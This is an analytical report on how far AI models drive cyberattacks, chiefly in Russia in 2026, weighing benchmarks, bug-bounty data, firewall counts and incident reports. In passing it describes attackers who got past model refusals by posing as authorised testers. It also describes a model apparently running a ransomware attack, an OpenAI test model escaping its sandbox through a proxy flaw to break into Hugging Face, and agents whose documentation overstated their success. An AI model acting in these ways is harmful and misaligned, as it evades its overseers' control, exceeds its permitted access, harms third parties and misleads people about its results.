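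The GPT-5.6 models did only "slightly better" than earlier ones. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws fairly straightforward, so the test mainly measures how consistently a model succeeds on a single attempt. OpenAI says it measures this partly because a consistent model may escape detection systems that look for large numbers of attempts. A better model could break into a site with fewer requests, so any count of firewall triggers could fall while attacks became more successful.

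Outside evaluators also compared GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, with its predecessor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the first two tests in the table, and Irregular ran the others.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks | Solve single hacking problems at expert level | 85% | 95% |
| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack inside a company network | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
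| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out an attack with several stages | About 25% of attempts | 28% of attempts |
| Evasion | Avoid detection by security tools | 54% | 56% |

The largest difference is in The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With only ten attempts, a gap this wide would appear roughly one time in twenty even if the two models were equally good. AISI elsewhere reports three successes in ten for GPT-5.5, so the score also varies between rounds of testing. The exercise starts after the attacker has entered the network, so it measures what might follow a break-in through a website. AISI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it access and told it to. The test networks had no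 active defenders and were much simpler than real ones.

FrontierCyber is harder because Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in current mobile phones, and Irregular estimates that the database flaw would have taken an experienced specialist several days. But GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of these flaws. Irregular judged the new model only slightly stronger overall, and still unreliable at completing many kinds of operation from start to finish.

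Developers also publish scores on exploit benchmarks, which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, and a model gets credit only if its attack retrieves a hidden code from the target. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 25.95% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security specialists, on 39.5%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The targets are programs written in C or C++, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. Attacking them successfully takes far more skill than a typical injection through a search box, so a rising score is poor evidence that everyday web attacks have changed.

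An attacker would also struggle to get this performance from the public version of a closed model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to approved users. These requests included bypassing logins and chaining several flaws together. The ordinary model may help much more often with a simple scan, which is hard to distinguish from a site owner's own check.

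### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker can run the model on private computers, where the developer cannot monitor it or withdraw access, and can undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. The abilities of open-weight models may matter more to criminals than those of the best closed models.

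AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

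Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, published on 16 October, was six to seven months. It used GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The two estimates rely on different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer. The lag also depends on how unevenly the leading models improve. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. After a jump like that, an open-weight model can improve quickly and still be many months behind.

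Z.ai's own results suggest that GLM-5.3 improved quickly. According to EvoLink, it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in Chrome's script engine and gives credit for partial progress. Closed models remained ahead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

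Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress of these models, but a weak model at a seventieth of the price could be the better choice for an attacker with a long list of poorly protected sites.

Such an attacker may not need the latest abilities. In one of OpenAI's exercises, a model must carry out advanced SQL exploitation against a simulated online retailer and then move through the network. GPT-5.3 Codex passed, meaning it succeeded at least once in 16 tries, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). AISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.3 Codex on separate hacking tasks. So by June, a free model could probably have managed at least parts of such an attack, two months before Positive Technologies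 recorded a jump in AI-marked events.

### More reports and a lower yield on a bug-bounty platform

Positive Technologies also runs Standoff Bug Bounty, a platform where companies pay outside researchers to report weaknesses in their systems. According to Kommersant, the platform received 18,400 reports between January and September 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700 of them, 48% more than in the same months of 2025. The number of confirmed critical or high-severity flaws rose by 68%, from 792 to 1,334.

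The first percentage understates the growth because it compares nine months with twelve. The 126% figure implies about 8,100 reports in 2025, and the table assumes that three quarters of them came in the first nine months.

| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | About 6,100 (estimate) | 18,400 | About 200% |
| Reports accepted | 3,200 | 4,700 | 48% |
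| Critical or high-severity flaws | 792 | 1,334 | 68% |
| Share of reports accepted | About 52% (estimate) | 26% | |

On this estimate, the platform received about 12,300 more reports than a year earlier but accepted only 1,500 more, or about one for every eight additional reports. Researchers found about one additional serious flaw for every 23 additional reports. They found many more real weaknesses overall, but the number of reports grew much faster.

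The exact fall in the acceptance rate is uncertain. CNews' *Итоги года на Standoff Bug Bounty* (2026) gives 7,870 reports and 2,909 acceptances for all of 2025, which is fewer acceptances than Kommersant gives for nine months of it. CNews counted only reports that were unique and qualified for payment, so Kommersant's figure may include duplicates. By CNews' figures, the platform accepted 37% of reports in 2025, still well above 26%. CNews classed 32% of accepted reports as serious flaws, or about 930 for the year, which is compatible with 792 by the end of September.

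Ivan Bulavin, the platform's product director, told Kommersant that AI tools were the main reason for the rise in reports. He may be right, but the platform was growing quickly before 2026. CNews reports that the number of registered researchers rose 74% in 2025, to 32,000, and that the programmes open to them more than doubled. Reports rose 61% that year and accepted reports 34%, so the share accepted was already falling.

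Other specialists told Kommersant how AI can lower it further. Alexander Kolesov, who heads security testing at the Russian company Innostage, said that newcomers from other fields type requests such as "break the site" into AI tools and submit whatever comes out as a report. Many of those reports describe flaws that don't exist. Luka Safonov, the founder of the rival platform BugBounty.Ru, said that the number of invalid reports was growing along with the total, and that his company now limits how many reports a new account can send. In early October, Google paused one of its programmes for open-source software because of automated reports, most of them invalid. The maintainer of curl had closed a similar programme in January.

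Attackers have less reason than bug hunters to care about a low success rate. A bug hunter who sends ten false reports may lose access to the platform, while an attacker can make ten thousand failed attempts on the bookshop and needs only one to work. The firewall also records the failed attempts. If attackers' results followed the platform's pattern, hostile requests would triple while the number of serious weaknesses they found rose by about two thirds. Bug hunters are an imperfect guide to criminals, but the same tools could plausibly produce this gap for both groups, in which case a count of firewall triggers would exaggerate the growth in danger.

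### Whether a model release caused the August jump

Klerk.ru linked the jump to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it wrongly dated to August. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but at first gave it only to selected partners, under pressure from the US government. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, after officials had run more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*.

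The August date may come from OpenAI's release of a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August. OpenAI measured about the same hacking ability in this version as in the July one. The new version passed 10 of 12 simulated attacks, whereas GPT-5.5 had passed 12 of 13. OpenAI also kept the July version in its coding agent, Codex, which is better suited than a chat window to carrying out a long series of commands.

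The public could use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of July, the month with the fewest AI-marked events that quarter. Positive Technologies suggested a learning delay in its investor blog, which is reasonable because attackers might have to rebuild their tools first. But the company didn't say how long the delay should last, and without a limit, almost any later jump in AI-marked events would fit this explanation.

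Many other models came out in the same weeks. Sankrityayan (2026), in *July 2026 AI Releases*, called July the busiest month so far for leading models. Willison (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 and a new DeepSeek model among that month's releases, and the investor Tunguz dated two large Chinese models to 16 and 19 July. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI*, 2026), and nezhar (2026), in *August 2026.3*, noted that six models joined a single ranking in one week. Park (2026), in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*, counted four leading Chinese open-weight models between 27 July and 25 August.

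| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Selected partners |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Closed, open to the public |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Open-weight, with the weights due at the end of July |
| 19 July | Qwen 3.8 | Preview, with an open-weight version by mid-August |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Closed |
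| By 2 August | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Open-weight |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated in ChatGPT | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open-weight |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved security specialists |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, with the weights due two weeks later |
| By 17 August | Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Closed and open-weight |

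From late June to the end of August, a new model or version came out at least every two weeks or so. A jump in attacks on any day in that period would have come soon after a release, even if releases had no effect on attacks. Positive Technologies published only how attacks compared from month to month, which makes it even harder to link the increase to a particular release.

Some other models are at least as good candidates as GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's weights were due just before August, and attackers could run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-5.5 is also possible, because AISI saw a much larger jump in hacking ability with it in April, and a delay of about four months would also lead to August. The published data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations from one another, or from the effect of spoofed AI names, which spread in the same month.

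Attackers' abilities can also improve without the release of a new model. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, and concluded that big gains do not always require a new model. The AI bug hunter's builders found that better software around an existing model can have a similar effect.

To test the claim properly, Positive Technologies would need daily attack counts from before April 2026, and would have to decide in advance how soon after a model's release a rise should appear. It could then check whether attacks rose after most major releases, including those nobody has linked to a surge. Markers identifying the model behind each request would be stronger evidence, because if GPT-5.6 Sol caused a jump, most of the additional requests should come from it.

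## Investigated attacks and successful break-ins

Investigators examining a break-in have evidence that a website firewall never records. If someone broke into the bookshop's server, investigators could recover the programs the attacker left, the commands that failed and the time between each failure and the next attempt. The clearest sign of AI is often the code. Positive Technologies' June study *ИИ в 2026* (2026) lists malware from several groups in which researchers found overlong explanatory comments, notes reading "generated at" and other traces of a language model. Many of the criminals had not tried to remove these traces.

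AI companies have another kind of evidence because they can see what their users asked a model to do. This shows them whether AI took part, which someone reading web traffic has to guess, but often not whether the attack worked.

Few such cases become public. Positive Technologies believes that most victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Investigators also depend on evidence the attacker left behind, so careless attackers are over-represented in the known cases. Security companies, in turn, tend to publish their most striking cases. Published cases can prove that a kind of attack has happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

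### Positive Technologies' June 2026 study

The study used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods attackers have used against organisations. The American organisation MITRE maintains it. The catalogue groups individual techniques, such as spreading malware on USB sticks, under broader aims called tactics, such as getting into a network. According to CNews' *Число техник кибератак с применением ИИ выросло вдвое с 2024 года*, Positive Technologies' analysts checked the techniques for confirmed uses of AI in real attacks, as they had in 2024.

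| Use of AI in the technique | Share of techniques |
|---|---|
| Criminals have used it in at least one real attack | 10% |
| Researchers have shown that it works | 26% |
| Possible after attackers solve some serious problems | 6% |
| Possible in theory but out of reach for now | 19% |
| Little or no benefit (the remainder) | About 38% |

The first figure was 5% in 2024. The doubling shows that AI has spread to more kinds of technique, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks used AI. One documented case moves a technique into the top row and further cases change nothing, so a surge in AI-assisted SQL injection like the one reported in October could leave the 10% unchanged. Recorded cases also stay on record, so the share can hardly fall, and part of the rise may come from researchers looking harder.

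Roman Reznikov, an analyst at the company, said in the announcement that fully autonomous attacks were beyond even the most advanced models. The study based this on experiments in which AI tools, under realistic conditions, only occasionally got further than exploiting a company's web resources, and a person had to direct them and carry out the remaining stages. So the company already thought in June that AI could handle the stage of an attack that a website firewall monitors.

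Two of the study's cases show what attackers could already do with AI. In late 2025 and early 2026, attackers got Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to help them by claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test. They used the models to gather information, find weaknesses and write attacks against Mexican government agencies, and stole hundreds of millions of records. The agencies could have fixed the weaknesses with ordinary measures such as timely updates. In the other case, a criminal of average skill used an AI tool to break into more than 600 FortiGate network security devices through open ports and weak passwords.

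### Whether AI can run a whole attack

An attack reported soon afterwards complicates Reznikov's statement. On 1 July, the cloud security company Sysdig reported an extortion attack that it believed a language model had run from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker entered an exposed server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server. The attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

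The best evidence that AI controlled the attack is the response to a failed login. A 15-line fix for the actual cause arrived 31 seconds later, sooner than a person could have worked out the problem and written the code. The attacker also acted on plain-language text planted on the target, which an ordinary scanner would not have understood. The code contained many comments explaining why each target was worth attacking. On their own, the comments would prove only that a model wrote the code, since a person could have pasted it in. The speed and the response to the planted text suggest that a model was also choosing the steps.

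Sysdig never saw the model's instructions. It doesn't know where the attacker got the database password, or whether anyone copied the data before deleting it. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a working wallet. Clark couldn't tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator had supplied it.

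Aaron Walton of the security company Expel objected that many reports had overlooked the person behind the model. He thought the operator looked like an amateur (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Nobody had kept the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

Sysdig and Walton can both be right, because they mean different things by autonomy. Sysdig's case probably counts as fully autonomous if that only requires that nobody steps in between the entry and the damage, but it doesn't if nobody can have chosen the goal or started the model either.

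An incident later that month came closer to the stricter definition, although people had still started the model and set its goal. IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), a digest from Japan's information technology promotion agency, summarises OpenAI's account of it. During an internal test with relaxed safeguards, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in the only proxy server connected to its isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model carried out about 17,600 operations between 9 and 13 July and gained access to some internal data and credentials. OpenAI said the model broke in to achieve the goal it had been given, and that nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI was running the model, so it didn't have to infer from an intruder's behaviour that an AI was in control.

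Fully autonomous attacks in the looser sense were therefore possible by July, although criminals did not have access to OpenAI's model in that state. Attacks using publicly available tools had mixed results. IPA reports that the security company Hunt.io saw an operator run an AI agent without human approval of its steps in an intrusion aimed at Thailand's finance ministry. Unit 42, another research team, described an attacker using the same agent software with a DeepSeek model, but the autonomous part of the attack failed because the target did not meet the necessary conditions.

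In November, Positive Technologies contradicted its June statement by announcing that its investigators had handled an attack carried out entirely by AI agents. In that break-in, mentioned earlier, data theft began about three hours after the intruders entered. None of these cases shows that such attacks are common. Sophos wrote in its 2026 report that fully autonomous intrusion campaigns had not been confirmed at scale.

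### AI use before an attack begins

Most of the known misuse takes place before the attacker contacts a victim. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity, and matches each account's requests to the ATT&CK catalogue.

| What the account holders used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
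|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

A firewall detects almost none of this. For example, if an attacker spent three weeks writing malware with Claude and then emailed it to the bookshop's accountant, the website's logs would contain no trace of the attack, and therefore no AI marker.

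The mapping also suggests that Positive Technologies' 10% understates what attackers try. The banned accounts had used Claude for 32 of the 64 techniques that ATT&CK lists for avoiding detection. The comparison is loose, because avoiding detection was the most common use and asking a model for help doesn't mean carrying out an attack. But a case becomes public only after an attack has happened and someone has discovered it and published it, so public cases inevitably lag behind what the AI companies can see.

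Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this. The way the score is calculated could also contribute, because it adds up the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. A more capable model can contribute more, so scores could rise even if the same people were making the same requests. The score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The sample includes only Anthropic users whose activity the company could describe in enough detail to map.

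Still, the content of the requests changed in the same direction. Requests for help developing tools fell by 12% between the two halves, while requests related to finding accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, which suggests that more of the users were working inside compromised networks.

In May 2026 Sophos found an unauthorised device in a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents were running on the device, writing malware and testing it against security products. The agents had separate jobs, such as running the tests or keeping the documentation, and a person reviewed the results. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos estimates that they did weeks of work in days. The attacker who ran them later stole data and deployed ransomware.

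The case also shows why an AI agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. The agents' documentation recorded near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos found that the recovered evidence did not fully support this. Sophos also found no AI inside the finished malware, so an investigator who had only the malware from a later victim might never have learned that agents helped write it.

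CICADA8, a Russian company that investigates break-ins, had described similar preparation in December 2025. According to CNews, it said that attackers in 2025 were actively using language models to write the scripts around an exploit and to disguise code. It said this made them several times more productive, but gave no number of cases.

Positive Technologies argued in June that professional spying groups gained most from AI, and that it would not let a beginner carry out complex attacks straight away, because an expert can recognise and work around a model's mistakes. The lost key in Sysdig's case fits that argument, since an expert would probably have noticed that the extortion could not work, but the victim still lost the records. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, and they saw more people of low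 and middling skill using Claude in live operations. Beginners may be getting much better at causing damage, even if they are still bad at making money from attacks.

### Successful attacks in Russia

Positive Technologies' count of successful attacks on Russian organisations rose by 40% in the year from October 2025 to September 2026. This is higher than the 30–35% rise the company had forecast for 2026, but the figures are not directly comparable because the forecast compares calendar years and the 40% excludes the last three months of 2026.

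| Period | Growth in successful attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 20–45% | Forecast from October 2025 |
| 2026 compared with 2025 | 30–35% | Forecast from October 2025 |
| October 2025 to September 2026, compared with the previous 12 months | 40% | Counted |
| 2027 | 30–40% | Forecast from November 2026 |

The company was expecting growth of about this size before the AI-marked traffic appeared. When it made the first two forecasts, it named rapid digitalisation and geopolitical tension as the main causes, according to CNews. It mentioned AI as a way to personalise phishing (tricking people with fake messages). AI therefore isn't needed to explain a 40% rise, although it may have contributed.

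The breakdown by industry suggests that politics is one cause of the increase. Attacks on telecoms companies rose by 86% and made up 9% of the total, CNews reports, which implies that telecoms accounted for about a seventh of the increase. Politically motivated hackers carried out 76% of the telecoms attacks, and 89% of the attacks disrupted the operators' work. In finance, the share of denial-of-service attacks rose from 14% to 44%. These attacks flood a bank's website with traffic from rented machines and don't require language models. Attackers were carrying them out long before such models existed.

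Attackers used malware in 67% of successful attacks and social engineering, or deceiving people, in 56%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one attack can use both, for example when an employee opens an infected email attachment, which a website firewall doesn't inspect. Attackers can also install malware after breaking in through a website, so the 67% may include web attacks.

Positive Technologies' incident response team worked on just over 100 projects, mainly in Russia and neighbouring countries, between October 2024 and September 2025. Intruders most often got in through flaws in web applications at the edge of the network (36%), and 28% of break-ins were through contractors. The 36% figure is based on only a few dozen cases, all from before the period of the AI count, but that is enough to show that attacks on websites matter. Fixing any flaw in the bookshop's search page closes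 one of the main routes that real intruders use.

### What 1.7 million attempts say about harm

Positive Technologies reported both the 1.7 million AI-marked exploitation attempts and the 40% rise in successful attacks, but the two figures measure different stages of an attack. The attempts are probably firewall triggers, and one attack can cause hundreds. The attacker in Sysdig's case sent more than 600 separate pieces of code. If each had triggered one firewall rule, about 2,800 attacks of that size would account for all 1.7 million attempts. For its June study, by contrast, Positive Technologies counted a phishing campaign sent to many addresses as a single attack.

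The two figures also describe different organisations. Every site in the firewall study was behind a firewall, and the company hasn't said how many attempts got through, so these sites could have faced eight times as many AI-marked attempts without any more break-ins. The successful attacks include victims with no such protection and others that were breached through their contractors.

Timing also limits the connection, because AI-marked events jumped in August and only the last two months of the 12-month count could reflect the jump. As a rough calculation, suppose Russia had 100 successful attacks in the first year and 140 in the second, that attackers normally got in through web flaws in 36% of them, and that break-ins through web flaws doubled in August and September. Without the doubling, the second year would have had about 132 attacks, so growth would have been 32% instead of 40%.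 Nobody has reported such a doubling, and it would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

This doesn't show that the attempts were harmless. An intruder who got in during September might go unnoticed until after the count ended, and many victims never report an attack. In Positive Technologies' authorised break-in tests, 80% of the Russian companies tested had outdated software with known flaws exposed to the internet. More attempts against such companies should eventually lead to more break-ins, whether or not the attackers use AI.

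Positive Technologies could test directly whether customers that receive more AI-marked attempts also suffer more break-ins. It could report how many of its firewall customers had a break-in through their website each quarter, and compare those that received many AI-marked attempts with those that received few.

### InfoWatch's one break-in in six

In September 2026 the Russian security company InfoWatch estimated that attackers use AI tools directly in about one in six recorded incidents and successful break-ins worldwide. Kommersant's *Искусственный отбор* (2026) reported the estimate, and ComNews' *ИИ атакует* (2026) gave it as 16%. Neither article explains how InfoWatch calculated it.

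InfoWatch's figure of 16% probably comes from IBM. IBM (2026) announced in July that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", 56% more than a year earlier. Dividing 25% by 1.56 gives about 16% for the earlier year. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, InfoWatch was repeating a year-old result that IBM had already replaced with a higher one.

IBM's figure of one in six, the share of breaches with AI involvement, doesn't show how many website attacks use AI, in Russia or elsewhere. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the latest report covers 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. The figure depends on what those organisations learned about their attackers, so it could miss hidden uses of AI and include some wrong guesses. Most of the AI-enabled attacks involved deepfakes, which are faked recordings or images of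 real people, or malware made with AI. A criminal who used a deepfake of the owner's voice to telephone the bookshop's accountant would count, even if no hostile request ever reached the website.

InfoWatch also reported that traffic from malicious AI bots had grown by 187% in a year, and that traffic from autonomous agents searching for weaknesses had grown almost 80-fold. Oleg Yablokov, a Russian wireless communications specialist, told Kommersant that a low starting point explained much of this growth, because autonomous agents still made up only 1.7% of AI traffic at the end of 2025. If all AI traffic grew by 187%, the agents' share a year earlier would have been about 0.06%. Yablokov also warned against applying global figures directly to Russia.

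This objection applies to the growth in traffic but not to the one-in-six estimate, because that is a share of incidents. Positive Technologies' figures for exploitation attempts have a similar problem, since they also rose from a very small number.

### The minister's "black October"

On 26 November 2026 Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister for digital development, said that the country had gone through a "black October" in which the number of cyber incidents rose sharply. Shadayev told a technology conference that large models were making a huge contribution to the growth, Interfax reported. The minister attributed this to models having lowered the skill needed to search for vulnerabilities and to AI agents now finding them on an industrial scale.

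The reports of the speech don't give the number of incidents for October or any earlier month. Expert, a Russian business magazine, reported the statement alongside Solar's count of 31,700 attacks, but that count and Positive Technologies' study both end in September, so neither can be used to confirm what happened in October.

Two published facts about October do little to support the claim about AI. Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, said its specialists had repelled 2,500 denial-of-service attacks that month, the longest lasting almost 11 days, according to CNews. Such attacks don't require searching for vulnerabilities. From 29 October to 1 November, hackers attacked Rosstat, the national statistics agency. They left a message in Belarusian and the logos of the Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, two groups that had claimed the July 2025 hack of the airline Aeroflot, Kommersant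 reported. Rosstat said it had found no compromised databases. Both groups were already established and had political motives, and none of the accounts mentions any sign of AI.

Shadayev may have had better evidence, since a minister can see incident reports from state bodies that outsiders can't. He also had a reason to stress the danger, because he used the speech to call for completely rebuilding the state's IT systems so they could survive attacks and recover quickly.

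The proposed mechanism is believable. CNews notes that Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October, about ten times the usual number, as one would expect if AI were speeding up the discovery of flaws. Shadayev added that Russia faces a particular risk because its domestic programs contain many open-source components whose code a model can easily read. To show that this happened in October, the ministry would need to publish its monthly incident counts and the number of cases in which investigators found that the attackers had used a model.
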